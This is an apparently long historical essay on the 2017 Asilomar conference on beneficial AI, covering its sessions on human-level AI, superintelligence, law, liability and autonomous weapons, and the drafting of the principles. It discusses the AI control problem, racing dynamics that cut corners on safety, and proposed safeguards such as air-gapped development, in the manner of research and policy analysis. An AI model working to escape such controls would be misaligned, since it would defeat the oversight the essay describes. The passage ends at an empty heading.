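Brynjolfsson returned to the effect of AI on jobs with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Using American payroll records, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since generative AI came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Software development, which some at Asilomar had recommended to truck drivers, was among the worst affected. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its peak in late 2022.

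## The second day: human-level AI and superintelligence

Saturday 7 January was about machines that could match or surpass people at almost everything, the subject on which the guests disagreed most. The programme on Conn's page divides the day into three parts. The morning's speakers discussed whether anyone would build human-level AI and, if so, when and how. The afternoon's speakers and first panel discussed what would probably follow "if human level general AI is developed". The last panel discussed what researchers could do now to improve the chances of a good outcome.

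Because of that "if", the afternoon session could start without agreement on the morning's question. Suppose one guest expects human-level AI in 15 years and another doubts that it will ever come. Both may want software that can detect when it faces a situation it can't handle, the first to keep a future superintelligence under control and the second to stop a car from hitting a pedestrian. If FLI had started the day with the research agenda, the second guest would probably have asked why anyone needed one. The morning session also covered how to stop AI systems from crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked, which a sceptic could discuss as well as anyone.

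The order's one weakness was that no session on Saturday covered how much of the field's time a research project deserves, which people can disagree about even when they all approve of the project.

FLI had also kept timing apart from consequences in Puerto Rico. Giving the research agenda a panel of its own was new.

### Bengio's keynote

The discussion of how to build human-level AI began in earnest on Friday morning. In *Creating Human-Level AI*, Bengio (2017) explained why deep learning had done so well at translation, vision and games, then stated on a slide that the field was "still far away" from its goal.

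He attributed much of the success to compositionality, building complicated things out of simpler parts. Suppose a program has to recognise people by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether they wear glasses or are children. These features can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, so a method that needs an example of every combination needs at least that many examples. A network that learns each feature separately, from 1,000 examples each, needs about 20,000, and can then recognise combinations that were not among its examples.

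The main obstacle was that every commercial success so far depended on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. The networks also took shortcuts. One might learn that a green background means an animal, because photographs of animals often have grass in them. Bengio wanted machines that could learn without labels, as two-year-olds learn basic physics, and discover the causes of what they observe. They would also need to imagine dangerous situations that they had rarely met. His list of what was missing included a real understanding of language and enough computing power for a model to hold as much knowledge as a person.

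Bengio thought an AI system could in principle understand the world without having much influence on it, but that people would want systems that act, and those systems would need human values. Because people disagree about ethics, he thought the systems would have to learn those values to some extent.

As of late 2026, "still far away" looks too pessimistic, since AI systems can discuss almost any subject and carry out long technical tasks. But Bengio was right that they would need much more computing power and a way to learn without labels.

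### The morning's talks and panel

Demis Hassabis gave the first talk on Saturday. AlphaGo, the Go program built by his company, DeepMind, had just won 60 games in a row against top professionals, as MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reported that DeepMind's leaders believed the self-learning methods behind AlphaGo offered a path to superintelligence. A program can play itself millions of times without anyone labelling the moves, but most problems outside games lack Go's fixed rules and clear winner.

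AlphaGo was also hard to understand. Slate Star Codex mentions that DeepMind employed a Go master to help explain the program's decisions to its programmers. But the obstacle Hassabis emphasised in January 2017 was political. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, quotes his warning that month of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. Hassabis thought such a race would be especially hard to prevent between national governments.

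He has since become more confident about the timing. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* lists him among researchers who think human-level AI may arrive this decade. In June 2026 he told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business that the world was already in "the foothills of the singularity".

Ray Kurzweil, the second speaker, had predicted for years that machines would reach human level by 2029, mainly because computing power kept growing exponentially. According to Big Think, he told the afternoon panel that people dismiss each advance, from chess to self-driving cars, as not really AI. He expected them to do the same with human-level AI, and to realise only after the controversy had settled that it had been around for a few years. In late 2026, his date no longer seems extravagant, and people are having an argument much like the one he described.

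LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, named common sense as the main obstacle. His example was the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". People know at once that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if the last word were "small", because they understand how objects work. LeCun thought machines would have to learn this as children do, by watching the world and predicting what comes next.

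LeCun argued that prediction gives a machine far more information to learn from than other methods do. In reinforcement learning, a machine gets an occasional score, worth a few bits. A human label provides between 10 and 10,000 bits. A machine that predicts the next frames of a video can check its guess against millions of bits, though they are less reliable. LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which prediction is the sponge, labels are the icing and reinforcement is the cherry. He also quoted a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so setting all the connections would take something like 100,000 pieces of information a second, which only the senses supply.

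LeCun's proposed machine would simulate possible actions before acting. One part suggests an action, a simulator predicts what would happen, and another part estimates how bad the result would be. The machine then takes the action whose predicted result is least bad. Prediction is hard because the future is uncertain. If a ball may roll left or right, a program that minimises its average error will predict a blur in the middle. LeCun hoped to solve this with generative adversarial networks, which pair two networks. The second rejects blurry predictions and so forces the first to choose one plausible future. He showed some predicted video and acknowledged that the problem was far from solved.

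To make the machine safe, LeCun proposed giving it an objective with two parts: a fixed safeguard, which he compared to an instinct, and a part that learned what its human trainers valued. The second part would learn to tell the trainers' actions from the machine's, while the machine learned to act more like the trainers. LeCun noted on the slide that "for once" he agreed with Stuart Russell. They agreed about learning values from people, but Russell (2017) wanted a proof that people would be better off with the machine, and LeCun offered none. Because LeCun's safeguard was fixed, its designers would also have to get it right the first time.

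LeCun was right that machines would learn most of what they know through prediction, but developers got furthest by predicting text. In 2026 he still argues that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

Eight people then formed a panel: Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Guru Banavar of IBM, Tom Gruber of Apple, Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. All eight built AI systems or directed people who did. Only Dragan also belonged to a research centre devoted to keeping advanced AI beneficial.

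She described another kind of obstacle when Conn interviewed her after the conference. Like Russell, she thought that people, including AI experts, were bad at specifying what they wanted from a machine, a problem that a better planner or a bigger network doesn't solve.

The guests did not agree on when superhuman AI would emerge. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), Selman said there was still "quite a spectrum of opinions" about its timing and breadth. The Future of Life Institute had also found little agreement on human-level AI at a New York symposium a year earlier. Leading researchers' predictions had not been very reliable. Metz recalls that LeCun thought a machine like AlphaGo unlikely two weeks before DeepMind revealed it. The afternoon's programme did not require agreement, and another hour of discussion would probably not have produced it.

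### Bostrom on control and governance

Shane Legg of DeepMind, Nick Bostrom and Jaan Tallinn gave the afternoon's talks. Bostrom and Tallinn then stayed on stage for the panel.

Bostrom (2017), in *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, began with the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had expected to beat AlphaGo "by a near landslide" but ended up feeling powerless. He then said that superintelligence would follow human-level AI. He thought a good outcome depended on solving two problems besides building the AI. The control problem is how to make an AI system do what its developers intend, however capable it becomes. The governance problem is how developers and governments should deal with one another, and who should benefit.

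Solving part of one problem may make the other worse, and Bostrom gave openness as an example. If developers publish their science and source code, a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. But openness also shortens the leading developer's head start, which Bostrom suggested would be a couple of years if developers share little, a few months if they share a lot, and zero if they share everything.

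If making a finished system safe takes an extra 12 months, a leader who is 24 months ahead can do the work and still be a year ahead. With a lead of only three months, the leader has to either launch the system nine months before it is safe or let a rival overtake. The same problem arises if a safe system at first performs much worse than an unsafe one.

Bostrom's third danger exists even if every AI system obeys its owner. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, at some level of technology, any small, reasonably competent group could destroy the world. If advanced AI gives people access to such technology, sharing that AI widely would be disastrous.

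He advised "openness for now" and preparation for a different approach later. To prepare, the leading groups would learn to coordinate or pool their research, gain the ability to withhold algorithms until it was safe to share them, and make credible promises to share the benefits. It is difficult to decide when "now" ends. Developers who are behind gain most from openness, so they have the strongest reason to say that it's too early to stop.

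### The superintelligence panel

The panel that followed was the most famous event of the weekend. Max Tegmark moderated it, as Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) records. The nine members were Musk, Hassabis, Kurzweil, Russell, Selman, Bostrom, Tallinn, Harris and the philosopher David Chalmers. They discussed what would probably happen if people built human-level AI, and what they would like to happen. Because the second question was not about forecasting, the philosophers had as much to contribute as the engineers.

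With nine people on the panel, each would get less than seven minutes in an hour. According to *AI Superintelligence* (Pepping, 2017), Tegmark partly solved this by starting with about three minutes of questions that the panellists could answer with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". The audience quickly learned where everyone stood, and the panellists could spend the rest of the time on the timescale, how to slow AI down, the risks and the benefits.

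Metz writes that the panellists passed a microphone along the row and each said superintelligence was possible, until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No". The audience laughed because everyone knew he thought it was possible and very dangerous. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* places Musk's joke at a different question, whether superintelligence would happen, to which Bostrom answered "probably" and the others yes. That version fits better with The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017), which reports that the panellists all said superintelligence was possible.

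The panellists disagreed about what would happen after AI reached human level. Musk thought a machine as smart as the most inventive human might become smarter than all of humanity within days, while others expected this to take years. Selman expected machines to surpass people in some areas long before they did in others. Harris criticised the idea that a distant date makes the problem less pressing. According to Big Think, he said that 50 or 100 years is reassuring only if we know that building AI safely will take less time. As for control, Musk wanted fast connections between brains and computers, and AI that anyone could have, so that no small group could become dictators. Giving everyone access to AI conflicts with Bostrom's warning, less than three hours earlier, about technology that any small group could use to destroy the world.

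The opening round was a good way to start a discussion, but it didn't measure opinion well because FLI had chosen the nine panellists. Hassabis was the only one who had also sat on the morning panel. LeCun and Etzioni, who both publicly doubted that superintelligence was an urgent problem, were not on stage. The Next Web still took the unanimous answer to mean that there was apparently no longer a debate about whether computers would become more intelligent than humans.

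Adding them might not have changed the first answer, since LeCun had just given a talk describing a path to AI. A more revealing question would have been how much effort researchers should devote to superintelligence now. Tegmark could have asked the whole audience to answer it by a show of hands.

### The research-agenda panel

The day's last panel consisted of Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Nate Soares of MIRI, Legg and Viktoriya Krakovna of DeepMind, Richard Mallah of FLI and Stefano Ermon of Stanford. They discussed what technical research could do now to make a good outcome more likely.

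Bostrom's slides had already listed 11 possible lines of research. Some would be useful whether or not human-level AI was coming. Work on adversarial examples, for instance, deals with inputs altered slightly to fool a system, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it. Interpretability research studies why a system made a decision. The case for other items depended more on the morning's question. Few people need a theory of how an AI system should reason about its own reasoning unless they expect a system that can do so. Soares's institute specialised in that kind of foundational work, while Krakovna's summary on Friday had also included anomaly detection, which is useful in ordinary software.

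The third question was therefore easier to agree on than the first, though the two were still connected. A sceptic and a believer could agree on perhaps half the list, but how each would divide money between that half and the rest depended on what they expected from AI, and when.

At least one sceptic, LeCun, joined the discussion, though he was not on the panel. In its newsletter, MIRI highlights his exchange with Soares about safety research, 22 minutes into the recording. Metz recounts that LeCun and other Facebook staff had once gone to dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house to try to talk Musk out of his fears about AI, and Soares directed an institute founded on similar fears. LeCun's participation supports FLI's choice of order, but all six panellists already thought safety research worth doing, as had the members of Thursday's red-team panel.

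### Was it a "coming-out party"?

Scott Alexander called the conference partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research", with the more respectable subjects giving sceptics an excuse to come.

The timetable supports him, since superintelligence had only one afternoon, with economics the day before and law the day after. But some guests saw it as a larger part of the event. Weld, the University of Washington computer scientist who had reservations about the principles, remembered "a lot of discussion" of it. Bengio told Conn that much of the conference had ended up being about how AI design could go wrong, and that he was also worried about people misusing AI. If the respectable subjects were only an excuse, it makes sense that guests who cared most about those subjects felt they got too little attention.

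Weld explained his objection in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. He expected machines to surpass people at one task after another, such as driving and reading medical scans, long before any machine could do everything. Each of these narrow systems could cause serious harm. He thought the danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on what it had the power to do. AlphaGo was brilliant but could not hurt anyone, while a much simpler trading program at Knight Capital had lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

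Weld therefore wanted more discussion of near-term risks, especially of how to make the outputs of machine learning systems explainable, so that a doctor could find out why a program recommends a treatment. Alexander, however, listed the lack of such explanations among the themes that kept coming up. The two may have attended different breakout groups, or Weld may have wanted solutions while Alexander was content to hear about the problem.

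Weld applauded long-term research and wanted some people to do it, but he complained that it distracted attention from problems such as unemployment, which would arrive sooner. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, took the opposite view in comments published by the Future of Life Institute. He argued that AI researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case. If they turned out to be wrong, they would still be in great shape. But that is true only if the preparation takes little away from other work, and Weld's point was that it uses up attention that other problems need.

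Toby Walsh, the Australian researcher on the takeoff panel, had a better answer to Weld. In Conn's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017), he said researchers were wrong to see aligning AI with human values as a long-term issue. He pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had produced racist and sexist messages, and to a sentencing program used in American courts, which he considered biased against black people. He thought that solving the problem for these simple systems might provide parts of a solution for more intelligent ones. If Walsh was right, much of the work on superintelligence would also help people soon.

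His answer leaves out two of Weld's worries, job loss and malicious use. A self-driving truck replaces its driver even if it is perfectly aligned, and an AI system that does exactly what its user wants is more dangerous when the user is a terrorist. The conference spent a whole afternoon on economics, but no plenary session dealt mainly with malicious use.

Alexander's claim about the effect on sceptics is harder to test. They may have changed their minds or may only have been polite to their hosts, and neither applause nor praise in an interview on the organiser's website shows which. Selman told Conn that he had seen "much more agreement" on the importance of safety than in Puerto Rico, but he had helped to organise both meetings.

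Anonymous surveys would have been better evidence. FLI could have asked in its survey before the meeting what share of AI research funding should go to long-term safety, and asked again afterwards. Actions that involved sacrifice or risk would have been better still, such as a sceptic moving a laboratory's money into safety research or defending the subject to hostile colleagues. The safety groups that Metz found at DeepMind and OpenAI in 2018 are weak evidence, because both companies already employed safety researchers who spoke at Asilomar.

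Later statements by the best-known guests were mixed. In March 2018, fourteen months after Asilomar, Etzioni clearly hadn't changed his mind. He criticised Harris on stage at a conference in Palm Springs, and said that among AI scientists it was "very much a fringe argument" that they should start worrying about superintelligence. Bengio admitted that he had thought less about safety before the meeting, which is more specific than general praise. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports that he and Andrew Ng agreed at Davos in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence, though not on how far or when. But AI had improved enormously in the eight years since Asilomar, which probably changed people's expectations more than the conference did.

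There is some evidence that the subject became easier to discuss. Dafoe told Metz in 2018 that people could now talk about the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". But TIME writes that as late as 2022, people considered it fringe even to acknowledge that human-level AI was possible. Dafoe had been at Asilomar and worked among people who studied AI's risks, so he may have noticed the change sooner than researchers elsewhere.

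## The last morning: law, policy and ethics

Most of Saturday's speakers had discussed how to make advanced AI do what people want. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that two of them, Kurzweil and Harris, had pointed out that people could still abuse even a perfect AI system. Preventing such abuse is a job for laws, treaties and institutions, and FLI scheduled discussion of these for the last three hours of the conference, from nine to noon on Sunday 8 January.

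The programme on Conn's page lists two talks, by the lawyer Matthew Scherer and by Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons at Oxford. Three panels made up the rest of the morning.

| Panel | Members | Minutes each, if the panel lasted half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | Martin Rees, Roff, Jason Matheny (IARPA), Steve Goose (Human Rights Watch), Irakli Beridze (UN), Rao Kambhampati (AAAI), Anthony Romero (American Civil Liberties Union) | 4.3 |
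| Law | Kate Crawford (Microsoft), Scherer, Ryan Calo (University of Washington), Kent Walker (Google), Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 6 |
| Ethics | Kay Firth-Butterfield (IEEE, an engineers' professional body), Wendell Wallach (Yale), Francesca Rossi (IBM), Huw Price (Cambridge), Margaret Boden (Sussex) | 6 |

### Seventeen people in three hours

Scherer and Roff each gave a talk and joined a panel, so 17 people had 19 turns to speak. Divided equally, the 180 minutes would give each turn about nine and a half minutes, with no time for introductions, questions or coffee. Panellists had less time than that. The recording of the law panel, *AI and law*, runs for 29 minutes and 53 seconds, or about six minutes a person. Calo, whose keynote on Friday lasted nearly 25 minutes, shared this Sunday panel with four others.

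Six minutes is long enough to state a position and answer one objection, but too short for a lawyer and the head of an AI company to work out, for example, what a regulator could realistically inspect. The Future of Life Institute's programme for the same three hours in Puerto Rico named only three speakers and three other panellists, which would have given each of them half an hour.

FLI used the extra places in 2017 to widen the subject. The 2015 session was about improving the law on autonomous systems to protect "the AI industry and consumers", and its main example was the lawsuits that makers of self-driving cars would face. None of the six people named for that session worked for a government, the UN or a rights group, but four of the seven on the 2017 policy panel did. The session's title now also mentioned international treaties and fairer algorithms.

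As in 2015, law came last, on a day when everyone left after lunch. This order had some merit, because people can regulate a technology better once they know what it does, and by Sunday the guests had listened to economists and engineers for two days. But the breakout sessions on the draft principles were on Friday and Saturday, so the groups couldn't discuss what Goose or Romero said on Sunday, when the people with the most experience of getting rules adopted and enforced had their session. If FLI had swapped law with Friday afternoon's economics, at least Saturday's groups could have discussed the law talks.

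### What governments had done since 2015

Calo's keynote on Friday partly made up for this. *Future of Life Institute 2017 Asilomar Conference* (2017) gives its title as "Law and Policy Development Since 2015" and notes that he used no slides. Calo (2017) summarised the same period in the abstract of another talk that year, *Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy*. He wrote that the Obama White House had held four workshops on AI in the summer of 2016, and that both houses of Congress had held their first hearings on the subject. The European Commission had formed a committee on robotics and AI law, and Japan had opened a Robot Policy Office.

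All this official attention did not oblige developers to do anything. Calo, who helped to organise one of the White House workshops, is quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) as saying that the idea was not for government "to step in and regulate AI". He wanted it to use other means, such as coordination between agencies and its power as a buyer. For example, a state buying software to advise its parole board can, without passing a law, reject any product that outsiders aren't allowed to test.

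The American part of this progress was also fragile. Donald Trump took office 12 days after the conference ended. Lin told Conn in April that since the election he had become pessimistic about building ethics into anything. He thought there were bigger problems than AI ethics if the rule of law was eroding.

### Who should regulate AI

Scherer treated AI as a "public risk", something mass-produced or widely distributed that could hurt many people who cannot prevent it themselves. Nuclear power and motor transport are older examples. *Public Risk Management for A.I.* (Scherer, 2017) sorted the methods industrial societies use against such risks into four groups.

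| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm | Legislation, agency rules, subsidies | Industry standards |
| After harm | Court judgments | Consumer choice |

Scherer found faults in all four. Regulators may never notice a risky AI project. The danger may also come from combining components that people in several countries made separately, without anyone planning the result. Consumers know less about the risks than sellers do, and insurers struggle to price a new technology or cover a large disaster. Scherer compared industry standards to a fox guarding a henhouse, since companies decide how much risk the public should bear and can abandon any standard they dislike. He said the usual outcome was weak standards or strong ones that nobody enforced.

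Even so, Scherer was hopeful about standards for AI. Large companies had taken an interest before any disaster, and engineers were letting lawyers and ethicists join in. Courts in English-speaking countries can also make a voluntary standard binding. For example, engineers might agree in writing that delivery robots should record their decisions, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. If a robot without a recorder then runs somebody over and the victim sues, the court must decide whether the manufacturer took reasonable care, and the written standard is good evidence of what a careful manufacturer does. If the victim wins, later courts can follow the ruling, so even companies that never accepted the standard have a reason to fit recorders.

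This addresses enforcement, but companies still help write the standard that applies to them. It also requires somebody to get hurt first, which is tolerable for delivery robots but much less so for anything like the superintelligence that the guests had discussed on Saturday.

IEEE was already drafting a transparency standard that would let users, accident investigators and courts find out how an autonomous system worked. Scherer supported it but warned that openness might also help people copy or misuse a product. He ended by telling the guests that they had to go beyond general statements of principle, and that they had a rare chance to shape policy "without going to a government for approval". Critics of closed meetings object to policy being shaped without that approval.

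Scherer had made a more formal proposal in an earlier article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which compared the institutions that might regulate AI. Legislatures have democratic legitimacy but lack expertise. Agencies can hire experts and act before harm occurs, though their independence may distance them from the public. Courts see detailed evidence about a single accident, but only after it happens. He proposed dividing the work among them. An agency would run a voluntary scheme to certify AI systems as safe. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, while the makers and sellers of an uncertified one would have to pay for any harm it caused.

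In an invented example, a company expects its robots to cause 50 accidents costing $100,000 each, and victims could prove negligence in 15 of them. If the robots are certified, the company pays only for those 15, or $1.5 million, rather than $5 million for all 50. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $3.5 million on getting certified, even without a ban. The incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage and has little financial reason to worry about the other $99 billion.

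### When nobody is to blame

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, had an FLI grant to study liability and presented his work to the grant holders on Thursday afternoon. *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Asaro, 2017) started from the fact that autonomous machines separate three roles: causing harm, being legally liable for it and being morally at fault. A careless driver who hits a cyclist has all three. When a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the car causes the injury, the manufacturer may have to pay, and possibly nobody is morally at fault.

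Compensation is the easier half of the problem. Courts can make manufacturers pay regardless of fault, or the state can run an insurance fund. But the law also punishes people, partly to deter them and others from doing the same thing, and punishment depends on somebody having made a choice. Asaro went through the law on children, animals, employees and slaves, where one party may be held responsible for what another does. He wanted people to keep meaningful control, including a kill switch, and not to delegate decisions to kill or to take away somebody's rights.

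Two further difficulties concern liability. AI100, a long-term Stanford study of AI, noted in its 2016 report that courts usually compensate only foreseeable injuries, whereas AI may behave in ways its designers do not expect. A manufacturer might therefore escape liability because its car was too unpredictable. Lin had the opposite worry. He told Conn that nobody blames a driver who swerves by reflex into the next lane, but that the same swerve by a programmed car looks like premeditated harm. The manufacturer might then be treated more harshly because the car did just what its program required.

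### Systems already in use

Three of the five law panelists worked for companies developing AI. Walker, Google's chief lawyer, had also been on the 2015 panel. Crawford worked for Microsoft but was the panel's strongest link to research on the harm algorithms were already causing.

In 2016, she and Calo published an article in *Nature*, *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so its records contained few bad outcomes for them, and the program rated them as low risk. Testing the program against those records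 would not have revealed the mistake, because finding it required knowing how the hospital worked.

Calo was concerned about people's ability to challenge such decisions. In Stanford CIS's *White House, University of Washington Co-host Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, he asks how somebody on a no-fly list could appeal if the only reason was a likelihood that software had calculated from masses of data. In his notes for Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gave the similar example of a prisoner who asks why he didn't get parole and learns that nobody knows or can find out. Alexander thought that would be hard to accept even if the program predicted reoffending better than any human.

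Altman's published views were about a different danger, superhuman AI. In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wrote that the US and all other governments should regulate its development, preferably through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how. Past a certain point, developers would have to work on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents. He answered the worry that regulation would give another country the lead by pointing to American companies' huge head start, an argument that weakens as rivals catch up.

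Two members of the panel had warned against attending too much to future AI, and a third had called for an agency to supervise it. These aims are compatible, because an agency with enough experts to test a frontier system could also test parole software. But legislators have limited time, and Calo thought they should spend it on present harms. In his roadmap for AI policy, Calo (2017) covers privacy, cybersecurity, tax and the displacement of workers, and suggests that talk of an AI apocalypse may be a distraction. The roadmap grew out of a talk three weeks after Asilomar, at the UC Davis Law Review symposium *Future-Proofing Law: From rDNA to Robots* (2017).

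Rossi was the only computer scientist on the ethics panel. In Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she credited people outside the AI community with being the first to raise the subject of bias, and said that whole conferences were now devoted to fairness. She also repeated Lin's analogy about colleagues who feared that ethics would slow them down. In the analogy, everyone would drive more slowly without traffic laws, for fear of what other drivers might do. This applies to rules that everybody follows, but a company that checks its software for bias while its competitors don't could still fall behind them.

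### Autonomous weapons and arms races

Autonomous weapons had also been part of the 2015 programme in Puerto Rico, where Roff's slides, *Law, Ethics, & Autonomous Weapons Systems*, covered the laws of war and the UN's discussions. By 2017, she and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, were using an FLI grant to compile a database of weapons already in service, made by the largest manufacturers in the five biggest exporting countries. Roff and Moyes (2017) reported 256 systems so far in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*.

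For each weapon they recorded 15 features, such as whether it could navigate, rank targets or change its own goals. They combined most of these into three scores between 0 and 1, for moving by itself, finding targets by itself and making its own decisions. With equal weights, a missile that can move, navigate and home in on a target, but can't stay in the air waiting for one, scores 0.75 for movement because it has three of the four features. If it can also share data with other missiles but has none of the other four decision-making features, it scores 0.2 for decisions. A treaty banning "autonomous weapons" would have to specify where on such scales the ban begins, and many ordinary weapons already score above zero.

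Roff and Moyes therefore concentrated on the human side, with the idea of "meaningful human control". They started from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and a person who presses a button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding why, isn't really in control. The next step was to define what control requires of the soldier, the commander and the political leadership. Krakovna's summary on Friday described these as the tactical, operational and strategic levels. People with different views had agreed on the term partly because it was vague, so each added detail risked losing some of their support.

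Human Rights Watch, where Goose directed work on arms, belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wanted to go further by banning fully autonomous weapons. A ban is easier to explain to the public and makes violations more shameful. A requirement of human control can cover weapons not yet invented, but inspectors can't tell from a drone how much thought its operator will give to a target.

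Asaro's grant talk covered autonomous weapons and police robots. He argued that after an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon, investigators could look at the programmer, the operator, the commander and the state and find nobody to convict, because war crimes require intent. He was stricter about police robots, concluding that they should never use force autonomously. Officers may use force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and to recognise one a robot would have to understand both the physical situation and the suspect's intentions. In most cases officers are also defending their own lives, whereas a robot has no life to defend and might be able to stop the threat without killing.

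In 2016, Roff and Moyes both spoke to expert meetings of the Red Cross and the UN's weapons talks, and Roff also presented at a British defence ministry forum. That December, the UN agreed to hold formal meetings on whether to regulate autonomous weapons, which Lin cited as slow but real progress. The new group of government experts met in Geneva the following November. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) said that no nation had announced plans to build autonomous weapons, but that the technology to build them for simple missions already existed.

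Guests used "arms race" for both competition in lethal autonomous weapons and developers' rush towards powerful AI. The principle with that name covers only the weapons, as Future of Life Institute (2017) explained in its series on the principles, and a separate principle covers the rush. Most of the lawyers and political scientists Alexander heard were interested in weapons, but some were thinking about the race between developers. He distinguished races within a country from races between countries. Congress can order two rival American companies to do their safety tests, but no legislature can order both an American company and a Chinese one, so the two governments have to negotiate and then each check that the other is keeping its word.

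### The other grants on governance

Wallach's project tried to bring together the people who would have to cooperate on these issues. He told the Carnegie Council that AI researchers at Puerto Rico hardly knew the people who had worked for years on machine ethics, accident investigation or the way pilots share control with computers. With FLI funding, The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, invited such people to three workshops with AI researchers. *Silo-Busting* (Wallach, 2017) reports that the first two had already exposed the obstacles. Participants used the same words differently, disagreed about how hard the problems were, and were split between near-term problems and existential risk. By 2018 Wallach thought the project had clearly achieved its goal of getting these groups to talk to one another. He was judging his own project, but Rossi, an AI researcher, agreed that AI researchers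 had learned they needed the other groups.

Wallach and the lawyer Gary Marchant also proposed an "issues manager" for AI, a small body that would monitor the field, point out gaps and find somebody to fill them. It would prefer industry standards, codes of conduct and insurance requirements to regulation. It could react faster than a legislature but would have no power over a company that ignored it. Scherer made the same complaint about voluntary standards, and Lin warned that society was "in for a rough ride" if norms and principles were its main defence.

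In a more abstract project, Bostrom was looking for the qualities that any good policy for the arrival of advanced machine intelligence should have, which Krakovna listed as efficiency, coordination and the common good. Policymakers can use these qualities to compare proposals before they know which technology will arrive. But the list can't settle conflicts between them, for instance when it is most efficient to let the leading company hurry but safest to make it wait for the others.

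Moshe Vardi had $69,000 from the Future of Life Institute for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and jobs, so that policymakers would hear about automation from experts and not only from alarming news stories. In *Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work*, Vardi (2017) told the workshop that he had postponed the summit twice, first because of the presidential election and then because of conflict between Democrats and Republicans. He asked the other grant holders whether the summit should present evidence that automation was hurting workers, or whether people now accepted this widely enough that it should go straight to remedies.

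### What has become law

Lawmakers have gone furthest with systems already in use. New York City has enforced a requirement for independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes rules on bias, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. IEEE published its transparency standard in 2022. An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 extends strict product liability to software, but it doesn't include the reduced liability for certified systems that Scherer wanted. A 2025 California law resembles part of Altman's proposal by requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Stanford CIS's *FTC Hearings #7*, Calo had thought it premature when an earlier California law made bots disclose that they weren't human. Governments began 2026 without a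 treaty on autonomous weapons, more than eight years after the UN expert group first met.

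## Small groups, the rule on quoting and what was published

On Friday and Saturday, the guests split into small groups from 1 to 3 p.m. to discuss the draft principles. People who never appeared on stage could change the text during these four hours. The public knows less about these sessions than about any other part of the main conference.

### From a long list to 23 principles

In Puerto Rico, guests had been free to skip the discussions on the beach. Ten groups sharing the 15 minutes for reports would have had a minute and a half each. That was enough for a meeting meant to collect research ideas, because a group could suggest a topic without anyone else's agreement. In 2017, every group had to work on a common text.

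The procedure, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, had five steps:

1. FLI read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. It looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles.
3. Before the conference it surveyed the guests, who suggested improvements and additions, and it revised the draft significantly.
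4. At Asilomar the small groups discussed the new draft. They came up with several new principles, better wording for others and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle.
5. FLI surveyed all the guests on every version and kept the principles that at least 90% supported.

The philosopher Patrick Lin approved of the first two steps. Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House had all published their own ideas, and Lin told Conn that FLI had done "something like a meta-analysis" of them instead of starting again. In medicine, a meta-analysis pools the results of many earlier studies.

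Starting from existing text saved the groups a great deal of time, but it also gave FLI most of the control over what they discussed, because it is easier to amend a sentence than to get a new one added. Some of the text also seems to have been settled already, since the final version still contains the "strict safety and control measures" that Bas Steunebrink had criticised at the workshop.

The groups also had little time. A group that went through all 23 principles in four hours would have had about ten minutes for each, or less than 80 seconds per person at a table of eight. The groups could have divided the list between them, but then fewer people would have examined each principle. With no time set aside for groups to report back, most guests probably learned what the other tables had proposed when they saw the options in the final survey.

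### At the tables

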